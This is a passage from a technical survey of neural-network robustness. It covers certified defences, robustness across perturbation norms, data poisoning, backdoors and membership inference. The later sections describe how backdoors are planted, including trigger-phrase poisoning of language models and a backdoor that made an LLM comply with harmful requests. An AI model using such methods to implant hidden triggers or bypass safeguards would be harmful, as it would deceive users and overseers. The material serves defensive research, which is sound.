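Incomplete verifiers are faster because they compute a simpler region that contains every possible output. If that region includes no wrong answers, the proof succeeds. Otherwise, the network may or may not be robust. The simplest version, interval analysis, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each unit. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two units copy it, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0, but interval analysis gives a range from −2 to 2 because it ignores that the two units always have the same value.

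A designer can try to choose a network for which the intervals are tight. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has interval bounds almost as tight as possible. Robust networks that interval analysis can check therefore exist. But Mirman, Baader and Vechev later showed in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that, for any network that classifies as few as three points, there is some true robustness claim about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Neither theorem describes what training will produce.

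Network size is the more immediate problem for verification. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, note that the computation required grows with the square of the number of units and layers, and that incomplete verifiers give loose bounds even on small and medium-sized networks. Verification also measures only the robustness a network already has. A Lipschitz architecture can limit a network's sensitivity and make its robustness provable with little computation, which is why Brau and colleagues favour it for systems that must respond in real time.

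### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate is a theorem that assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Many programs also estimate how much a matrix can stretch a vector by using a method that approaches the true value from below. Stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 32 layers, the claimed radius can be about 38% too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in the published code for GloRo, a certified design. The code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples within that radius existed for an even larger share of the digits. LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so its bound also depends on how well the software controls rounding errors.

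Even a sound certificate proves only that an answer is stable. If a network labels a cat as a dog with a wide enough gap, the certificate guarantees that the label will stay "dog" throughout the certified radius. Certified accuracy avoids this problem in tests by counting only correct answers, but a user who receives a certificate for a new image doesn't know whether the answer is right.

Massena and colleagues partly address this problem with a method that returns a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. It uses a Lipschitz bound to make the set large enough to contain the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even under attack. This probability is an average over all images, and it holds only if new images, before any attack, come from the same source as the calibration images. For a difficult image, the set may be too large to be useful.

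A certificate also applies only to changes within its radius, measured in a specific norm. Rotating a photograph slightly can change its pixel values by far more than any radius in the tables above while leaving it easy to recognise. Designers can use other distances, though each certificate covers only the distance chosen. For example, Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method that certifies text classifiers against a limited number of edits.

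An attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images with changes that resembled faint shadows or shifts of colour. These changes were large in the certified norm but hard for people to notice. The networks gave the altered images wrong labels with large certified radii. The certificates were valid, because small further changes would not have altered the wrong labels.

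## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to others?

Robustness carries over only in part. Training a network against one kind of change usually gives it some protection against similar changes, but may give it almost none against different ones. In a 2023 comparison of 16 defended image classifiers, each did worse than random guessing under at least one attack.

The strictest measure here is union accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every one of several types of attack. It can be much lower than accuracy under any single type. If a network classifies 60% of images correctly under ℓ1 attacks and 60% under ℓ∞ attacks, its union accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

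### What one norm guarantees in another

The usual budgets on CIFAR-10, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) also use in *Adversarial Frontiers*, are 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. An attacker can change all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 under the ℓ∞ budget, but only 254 of them by that much under the ℓ2 budget and 382 under the ℓ1 budget. However, the ℓ1 budget also lets an attacker change 12 values across their whole range, from 0 to 1, which is about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit.

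For any change δ to an image with d values, the norms obey

|δ|∞ ≤ |δ|₂ ≤ |δ|₁ and |δ|₁ ≤ √d × |δ|₂ ≤ d × |δ|∞

These inequalities convert robustness in one norm into a weaker guarantee in another. For example, if no ℓ2 change up to 0.5 fools a network on some image, then no ℓ∞ change up to 0.5/√3,072 can fool it either, because every such change has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5. The same reasoning gives the rest of this table:

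| Robust to every change up to | Guaranteed in ℓ∞ | Guaranteed in ℓ2 | Guaranteed in ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 in ℓ2 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 in ℓ1 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

Perfect robustness within the ℓ∞ budget guarantees robustness only to ℓ2 changes up to 6% of the usual ℓ2 budget and ℓ1 changes up to 0.3% of the usual ℓ1 budget. A real network may be robust to larger changes than this guarantee covers.

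Robustness in two norms can guarantee robustness in a third. Suppose a linear classifier with weights w classifies an image correctly by a margin of m. An attacker with budget ε can reduce the margin by ε × |w|₁ in ℓ∞, ε × |w|₂ in ℓ2, and ε × |w|∞ in ℓ1. If the classification survives the usual budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 12 in ℓ1, then |w|₁ is below m/(8/255) and |w|∞ is below m/12. Since |w|₂² is never more than |w|₁ × |w|∞, the classification also survives every ℓ2 change up to √(12 × 8/255), or 0.61, which exceeds the usual ℓ2 budget. Deep networks are not linear, so for them this is only a reason to expect that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness are the hard pair to achieve together.

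### A task on which no classifier can resist both

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that on one simple task, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness exclude each other. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 input values:

- One strong value, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak values comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

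Take d = 10,000, α = 3 and p₀ = 0.95, so that η = 0.03. A single weak value has the correct sign 51% of the time. But the sum of all the weak values has a mean of 300y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time.

One attacker may change every value by up to 2η, which is 0.06. That is enough to shift the sum by 600 and reverse its mean, but far too little to change the sign of x₀. The other attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 2. That is enough to turn x₀ from +1 to −1, but it shifts the sum by at most 2. Two simple classifiers fail in opposite ways:

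| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ changes up to 0.06 | ℓ1 changes up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong value | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak values | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The proof shows that even a cleverer classifier cannot combine the two, because some inputs could have come from either label. An input whose strong value looks like label +1 and whose weak values look like label −1 could be an example of +1 whose weak values the ℓ∞ attacker has shifted, or an example of −1 whose strong value the ℓ1 attacker has flipped. Both cases produce the same distribution of inputs, so no classifier can tell them apart.

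Let p be the probability that a classifier answers +1 on these inputs, and q the probability that it answers +1 on the opposite mixture, where the strong value looks like −1 and the weak values look like +1. Its accuracies are then

under the ℓ∞ attack: ½ × (1 + p − q)

under the ℓ1 attack: ½ × (1 + q − p)

The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks always add up to 1. The best possible attacks are at least as effective, so the accuracies under them add up to at most 1. Their average therefore cannot exceed 50%, which a classifier could achieve by always answering +1. This holds for any classifier, regardless of its architecture or training method.

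Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar conflict between ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts of an image. Here, a rotation or shift can move the strong value to any of N positions, which hides it among the weak ones. A classifier can ignore those positions and rely on the remaining weak values, but the ℓ∞ attacker can reverse them. The average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

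The conflict depends on the size of the budgets. In the numerical example, cutting the ℓ∞ budget from 0.06 to 0.015 leaves the sum of the weak values with a mean of 150y under the ℓ∞ attack, and its sign is correct 93% of the time. The ℓ1 attacker still can't move the sum far, so one classifier resists both attackers. The theorem therefore applies to budgets large enough to reverse each group of features, and does not show that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness always conflict.

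### How far real images behave this way

Tramèr and Boneh warn that their distribution is much simpler than real data. They tested for the same conflict on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by training one convolutional architecture against different attacks. The budgets were 0.3 in ℓ∞, 10 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2:

| Attack used in training | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
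| ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Strongest of the three for each image | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave no more ℓ1 robustness than ordinary training did. A network trained against all three types of attack classified 52.4% of inputs correctly under every type. If it had matched the three networks that were each trained against one type, that figure might have reached 71.8%, the lowest accuracy any of those networks had against the type it was trained on.

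Gradient masking explains part of this shortfall. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and the ℓ∞-trained network had learned filters that respond only to values above a threshold such as 0.3. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past that threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can, but the filter's gradient is zero below the threshold, so it gives PGD no information about which pixels to change. The network kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but 14.0% under an ℓ2 attack that doesn't use gradients. The network trained against all three norms also learned thresholding filters.

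On CIFAR-10 the conflict was milder than in the theorem, where no classifier can beat guessing against both attacks. Networks trained against a single attack scored 71.0% against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and 66.2% against ℓ1 changes of up to about 7.8. A network trained against both classified 61.1% of images correctly under both attacks, about five points below the 66.2% it could have reached at most by matching the single-attack networks. Real images evidently contain features that remain useful under both attacks, at least at these budgets.

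The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks also reached 100% accuracy on their training images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised images because they could not find features robust to both attacks. The experiment used only one architecture on CIFAR-10, so it can't show whether such features are scarce in the data or merely hard for that architecture to learn.

Robustness also carried over unevenly. The CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ1 attacks kept 53.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, but the one trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept only 16.4% against ℓ1 attacks. On MNIST, where the ℓ∞ budget was much larger, ℓ1 training gave no robustness to ℓ∞ attacks.

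Even union accuracy assumes that the attacker picks one type of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker combine two types, spending a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. Against a linear classifier, mixing two norms gains nothing. If one attack at full strength shifts the score by a and the other by b, the mixture shifts it by βa + (1 − β)b, which is never more than the larger of the two. Rotations don't add up in this way, and combining them with ℓ∞ changes did much more damage:

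| Data | Attacks | Attacker chooses one | Attacker may combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

### Attacks that the training left out

Defenders can train a network on attacks they know in advance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA to test networks against attacks the defender did not anticipate. Its six attacks are ℓ1 changes, elastic warping and four new ones. In the new attacks, the attacker adds fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise, or alters the frequencies that the JPEG format stores, and in each case optimises the details to fool the network. Random snow barely affects a classifier, but snowflakes optimised by an attacker can cause confident errors.

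Kang and colleagues scored each network by its accuracy over six strengths of an attack, as a percentage of the accuracy that adversarial training on that same attack achieves. Some of their results on 100 ImageNet classes follow, with training budgets on the 0–255 scale:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
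| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Some robustness carried over, since every adversarially trained network in the table beat the ordinary one on the held-out attacks. But raising the ℓ∞ training budget beyond about 4 to 8 made the network worse against the held-out attacks. Selecting a network by its ℓ∞ score would have meant choosing one with less general robustness.

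Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). The types included ℓp changes, colour shifts and small displacements of pixels. For each attack, they expressed a network's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack.

The best average score was 67.8, but the best worst-case score was 3.3. Because the reference network's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the network that scored 3.3 had an accuracy of at most 3.3% under its worst attack, compared with 10% for random guessing. Elastic attacks, which warp the image, were especially hard to resist, and no network averaged more than 38.5 on them.

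The network with the highest average score was trained on all three norms and used extra data. A network trained only on ℓ2 attacks, with a million synthetic images, scored nearly as high, at 65.4. In Dai and colleagues' own training experiments, more data raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same, and longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case.

They also compared four sizes of ResNet, and the two smaller ones, with 18 and 34 layers, generally scored higher than those with 50 and 101 layers. Larger networks usually do better against the attack they trained on, so the larger ResNets may have used their extra capacity to fit that attack too closely.

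### Training on what people notice

If robustness fails to carry over because each norm measures the wrong thing, training with a better measure of distance might protect against many attacks at once. In 2021, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed adversarial training with a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares how the inner layers of a trained network respond to two images. LPIPS is meant to match human judgements of similarity better than an ℓp norm does. They reported robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, recolouring and spatial distortion, although they had not trained on any of these directly.

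Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the perceptual attack was the strongest in those tests and could already do much of what the others could. The results are therefore weaker evidence about unforeseen attacks than they first seem. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal report that penalizing how far the network's internal features can move within the training budget improved accuracy under perceptual attacks by 21%.

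Perceptual training, with and without this penalty, took the top two places in MultiRobustBench's worst-case ranking, but its scores of 3.3 and 3.0 mean that it gave almost no protection in the worst case. Both networks had clean accuracies of only about 72%, among the lowest of the 16 networks.

### Rankings that depend on the test

More recent networks have the same weaknesses, although the size of the gap is uncertain. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint about a testing toolkit, evaluated ten CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench ranking. On average, their accuracy in their weakest norm was 23.5 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy, and ℓ1 was consistently the weakest.

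The 23.5-point figure is not a reliable measure of how much robustness the best networks lose, although its direction agrees with the 2019 CIFAR-10 results. The preprint's abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but its results give that gap as 11.2 points. Talluri used only one ℓ1 attack and took the lowest accuracy in any norm, which can be higher than the union accuracy. The size of the drop also depends on which attack budgets are included, and those listed range from 0.01 to 0.3 in ℓ∞ and from 1 to 10 in ℓ1.

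Better evidence comes from Scionis and colleagues, who studied how rankings change with the budget. They searched for the smallest change that fools a network on each image. This gives a curve of the network's robust accuracy at every budget, and the curves of two networks can cross. Suppose every image needs a change of 0.6 to fool network A, while for network B half of the images need 0.3 and half need 1.0. At a budget of 0.5, A scores 100% and B scores 50%, but at 0.8, A scores 0% and B still scores 50%.

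Crossings of this kind were common among 30 published defences. When Scionis and colleagues changed the ℓ2 budget from the one RobustBench uses, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places. In one pair that swapped places under ℓ2, one network was trained against three norms and the other only against ℓ∞.

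These curves also depend on the attacks used, so Scionis and colleagues compared their attacks with AutoAttack. They tested both on 13 networks that they had not used to choose their attacks. Their largest set of attacks came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known results on all 13 in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞.

One proposal is to rank defences by the area under the whole curve, relative to an imaginary network that matches the most robust real one on every image. This avoids having to choose a budget, but the score depends on which defences are compared. Each norm also has its own ranking, so picking a single winner still requires deciding how much each norm matters.

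### A network with a specialist for each norm

Tramèr and Boneh note that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a different type of change, may be robust to neither. An architecture that combines several specialists, each of which does well in its own norm, may therefore not be robust in all of those norms.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, use a mixture of experts instead. In this architecture, a small component called a router looks at each input and sends it to one of several alternative versions of a layer, called experts. They build the network as follows:

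1. They train one network against ℓ1 attacks and another of the same form against ℓ∞ attacks. Call their weights θ₁ and θ₂.
2. They join the two with a curve of networks whose weights are (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂, where t runs from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only ω, which sets how the curve bends, so that networks all along it resist the three norms.
3. They discard every network on the curve whose accuracy in its weakest norm is more than two points below the best such figure.
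4. From those left, they pick the most accurate on clean images and the most accurate in each of the three norms.
5. They copy the three layers that matter most for robustness from each of these four networks, to serve as experts. The other layers come from a single network that all inputs share.
6. They train the experts and routers together on clean and attacked images.

Step 3 guards against an attack on the router. An attacker making ℓ∞ changes could try to get the router to send the image to the ℓ1 expert, so every expert needs to be reasonably robust in every norm. Robustness varied along the curve roughly as expected from the argument for linear classifiers. ℓ1 robustness was highest near one end, ℓ∞ robustness near the other, and ℓ2 robustness in between.

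Zhang and Wang compared the result with two earlier methods under AutoAttack. MSD trains a single network on the strongest of the three attacks for each image, and ERMC also uses curves between networks. On CIFAR-100, at the usual budgets, the averages were:

| Method | Clean accuracy | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERMC | 55.7% | 17.4% | 35.9% | 18.3% |
| MSD | 54.7% | 24.9% | 33.2% | 17.6% |
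| Robust CurveMoE | 58.3% | 28.4% | 36.5% | 19.7% |

Its union accuracy was 2.4 points higher than that of the better earlier method, and 2.1 points higher on 100 ImageNet classes, where the network was a vision transformer. An image counts towards union accuracy only if the network still classifies it correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, so union accuracy on CIFAR-100 is at most 19.7%, and at least four images in five still fail under at least one of three small changes.

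The improvement is useful because accuracy rose in every column, rather than rising for some norms and falling for others. But the method adds weights and training as well as routing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture. Choosing a single expert is also a discontinuous step, much like the rounding that has made gradient attacks on other designs less effective. An adaptive attack aimed at the router would be a harder test than AutoAttack.

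### When the answer ought to change

So far, a change in the network's answer has always counted as a failure. In 2020, Tramèr and different co-authors drew attention to the opposite failure. In an invariance attack, the attacker changes the input so that the correct answer is different, but the network still gives its old answer.

Filling a five-pixel gap at the top of a handwritten 4 with a white line two pixels thick can turn it into a 9. This changes ten pixel values from 0 to 1, so the change has an ℓ1 size of 10, exactly the ℓ1 budget in Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST experiments. The usual test counts a network as robust if it still answers "4", which is now wrong, and penalizes it for correctly answering "9".

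More generally, let r(x) be the distance from image x to the nearest image with a different correct answer. If a network gives the same answer for every image within distance ε of x, and ε is larger than r(x), it must be wrong about at least one of those images. A certificate with such a radius would prove the error. The open 4 has a small r(x), while a bold, round 0 may need far more ink before it looks like anything else. No fixed radius suits both, because one small enough for the 4 gives the 0 less protection than it could have, while a larger one that suits the 0 forces errors on the 4.

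The threshold filters on MNIST show how training can produce this fault. A network that almost ignores pixel values below 0.3 resists ℓ∞ changes of that size, but it will also tend to miss a faint grey stroke that a person can read. Kang and colleagues faced a related problem when choosing the maximum strength of their attacks. Some distortions confused people while adversarially trained networks still scored above zero, so the researchers capped the strength at the point where people became confused.

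A designer could avoid the conflict by giving each image its own radius, just below r(x). But finding r(x) requires knowing the correct answer for every image near x, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve.

### What a list of attacks can establish

Adding attacks to a test can only lower a network's union accuracy or leave it unchanged, and no list of attacks is complete. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the nine attack types in MultiRobustBench are a selection from an infinite set of changes that leave an image's class the same to a human eye.

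In their 2022 paper, Dai and colleagues distinguish the set of changes S that the defender planned for from the set T that the attacker uses. If T lies entirely within S, a network that withstands every change in S also withstands the attacker, so even an attack with a new algorithm needs no new test. Showing that a network withstands every change in S takes a proof, or at least a very thorough search of S.

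If T contains changes outside S, anything further depends on assumptions about the network. Dai and colleagues split the network into a part h that computes features and a final classifier. They prove that the average worst-case loss under T exceeds that under S by at most

ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, σ bounds that of the final classifier, and V(h, T) is the average, over images, of the greatest distance between the features of two versions that T allows. An architecture can keep σ small, and a Lipschitz design can keep the features from moving much when the pixels barely move. But V(h, T) depends on the attacker's set, and for an attack that nobody has invented yet, nobody can calculate it.

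Testers have no way to calculate how well a network's robustness will carry over to new attacks, but they can hold some attacks back during training and then test the network on them, as Kang and colleagues did. Good results make it more plausible that the network will resist other attacks of a similar kind. They do not give the probability that it will resist the next attack, because attackers don't choose at random from the tester's list and can study the finished network to find a method the list left out.

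## Can an architecture resist poisoned training data and theft of information?

No known architecture prevents data poisoning or information theft. A network learns the consistent patterns in its training data, including any that an attacker has planted, and the informative answers that make it useful also give attackers information. The most effective defences control how engineers divide the training data, who runs the training and what users can see. Some methods that protect a network from altered inputs also make it easier to poison or cause it to reveal more about its training data.

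### How an attacker plants a backdoor

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called a trigger, in the training data. In the simplest version, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and gives them all the same label, such as "dog", whatever they show. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, used a 3 × 3 checkerboard as the trigger and put it on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. A ResNet-18 trained on them classified 94.7% of clean test images correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. But the network gave the attacker's chosen label to every test image that carried the checkerboard.

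In a clean-label attack, the attacker marks only pictures that really show dogs, so all the labels are correct and the poison is harder to spot. In other poisoning attacks, the attacker uses no trigger and tries to make the network misclassify particular unaltered inputs.

A theorem suggests why changing the architecture is unlikely to prevent backdoors. The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that any training procedure that installs a trigger rule through the labels of poisoned examples is also a method of learning that rule from examples. The proof assumes nothing about the network's architecture. An architecture immune to every small-patch trigger would therefore be unable to learn that a small patch matters, so it would probably miss small details that distinguish real classes.

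### Whether form or size changes the exposure

Architecture can still affect how easily a particular attack succeeds. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) reports a clean-label attack that marked 5% of the training images with a small sticker. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 64.1% of test images against a ResNet-32 and on 99.9% against another convolutional network, but the two networks were also trained with different settings.

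Adding layers that filter noise out of the network's internal features had no consistent effect. It lowered the attack's success rate from 17.2% to 9.6% on handwritten digits, but raised it from 64.1% to 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 6.9% on ImageNet.

Larger networks seem easier to backdoor. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of backdoor triggers in image classifiers, found that models with more weights were more vulnerable, and suggested that they can learn a complex pattern from only a few examples.

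*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how model size affects poisoning, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers trained 72 models in all, with three runs of each configuration.

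The attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents at every model size and failed with 100 at every size. The larger models were not much harder to attack, even though the poison was a much smaller share of their data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. After the trigger, the models' output became gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text.

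Souly and colleagues also found that in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests.

All the models trained from scratch in these experiments were dense transformers, which use every weight for every piece of text. The experiments therefore compare sizes of one architecture and don't show that a different architecture would be equally exposed. The backdoors were also simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

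### When the attacker does the training

Many organisations pay others to train their models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects (one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem). Their two kinds of construction rest on different assumptions.

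One backdoor works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a small component that checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the component overrides the classifier's answer. For example, the trainer could get a loan application approved by hiding a signature in the least significant digits of the amount requested.

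This construction assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography makes the same assumption. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. Someone who inspects the network might notice the added component, because the construction does not hide it.

The other kind of construction stays hidden even from a buyer who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random and stay fixed while training sets only the output weights. In one version, each hidden unit computes

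cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random constant. The dishonest trainer draws the weights from a distribution that looks random but has a secret direction. Adding a small secret change k to any input moves every unit by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. A unit at cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81, for instance, moves to cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81. When every unit changes sign, so does their weighted sum, and the classifier's answer flips.

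Detecting the false randomness would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar construction for ReLU networks depends on a different hardness assumption. Neither construction applies to deep networks in which every layer is trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. The cosine backdoor is also easy to steal, since anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out k.

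Even so, the result shows that a buyer cannot judge a network by its architecture alone. An honest network and a backdoored one can have the same form, training data and training algorithm, and differ only in the random numbers used at the start. Even if a training method always produced robust networks, a dishonest trainer could deliver a network that gave the same answers as a robust one in every efficient test but had an adversarial example near every input.

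A buyer can get some protection against backdoors by computing a Lipschitz certificate for an image from the delivered weights. The certificate holds whoever trained the network, so no backdoor can alter the network's answer through a change to the image within the certified radius. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a form of randomised smoothing. However, a trainer who knows the radius or the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

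Attackers who control only the data have less power. Kaneko proves that a defender can reconstruct a trigger rule planted through poisoned labels by rerunning the training. The defender needs the weights, knowledge of the training procedure and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. This works for any architecture, but some of the examples must contain the trigger, and obtaining those may be the hardest part.

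### A vote among networks trained on separate data

The best-known way to prove resistance to poisoning is to limit how much of the system each training example can affect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate network on each, and returns the class that gets the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote.

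Suppose 50 networks classify an image and 30 vote "cat", 14 "dog" and 6 for other classes. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the gap by two. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed list, here "cat":

| Examples added or removed | Votes for "cat" | Votes for "dog" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 14 | cat |
| 8 | 22 | 22 | cat |
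| 9 | 21 | 23 | dog |

The answer is therefore guaranteed not to change under any 8 additions or removals. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, so the same vote also guarantees the answer against any 4 alterations.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each network sees only a small share of it. With 50 parts on CIFAR-10, each network trained on about 1,000 images and averaged 56.4% accuracy. Their vote was right on 70.2% of clean images, compared with about 94% for an ordinary ResNet-18. The median certificate was 9, meaning that at least half of the test images were classified correctly and would still be after any 9 additions to or removals from the 50,000 training images. With 250 parts, clean accuracy fell to 55.7% and the median certificate to 5.

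The method works much better on easier data or against weaker attackers. On handwritten digits, splitting the training data into 1,200 parts gave 95.9% clean accuracy and a median certificate of 448. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every network can safely learn general features from all the unlabelled images. With this approach, splitting CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts gave 89.0% clean accuracy and a median certificate of 392 changed labels. *Finite Aggregation*, a 2022 extension that uses each example to train several networks, gives stronger certificates.

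The vote also protects against backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this holds only if the trigger would not fool networks trained on clean data. The vote therefore does not protect against ordinary adversarial examples. The guarantee comes from separating the data, so the individual networks can have any architecture.

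Scaling the method to language models would be difficult. Souly and colleagues added 250 documents to the training data in their experiments. Certifying an answer against that many requires a lead of 500 votes, and so at least 500 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text or less.

### When one defence weakens another

A network that resists altered inputs may reveal more about its training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested this with membership inference attacks in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. They guessed that a record was in the training set whenever the network gave the correct class a high enough confidence. Half of the records they tested came from the training set, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack was right 57.4% of the time against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 74.9% against one trained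 with the method of Mądry and colleagues.

The adversarially trained network withstood PGD on 96.1% of its training images but only 46.6% of test images, which made the training images easy to recognise. Raising the perturbation budget used in training from 2/255 to 8/255 increased the accuracy of the attack that identifies training images from 64.5% to 74.9%. Wider networks also leaked more, a problem for designers because adversarial training usually needs a larger network than ordinary training.

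Later researchers accept that this conflict exists but have shown that it can be reduced. Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, note that several experiments have found it but nobody has proved it inevitable. They used LiRA, a stronger membership attack, and set it to wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members as training images. Against CIFAR-10 networks with standard adversarial training, it identified 20.3% of the training images. A penalty that discourages large differences in loss between training examples lowered this to 12.4% and reduced robust accuracy by about one point.

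Their results also show that more robust networks don't always leak more information about their training data. Networks trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, had higher robust accuracy than those trained with the standard form (44.4% against 36.0%), yet LiRA identified only 12.1% of their training images. But the comparison includes no networks trained without adversarial training, so it doesn't measure how much leakage adversarial training adds.

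*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that earlier tests overstated how well LiRA works, especially against networks trained to avoid overfitting. The correction may matter less for adversarially trained networks, because they often fit their training images far better than new ones.

Differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one example by adding noise during training, is a more general defence against this leakage. But in Luo and Li's experiments, combining it with adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.3% to 38.6% and robust accuracy from 36.0% to 23.9%.

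Robustness to altered inputs can also make backdoors easier to plant. Weng and colleagues measured how often their sticker attack succeeded against differently trained networks:

| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with denoising layers |
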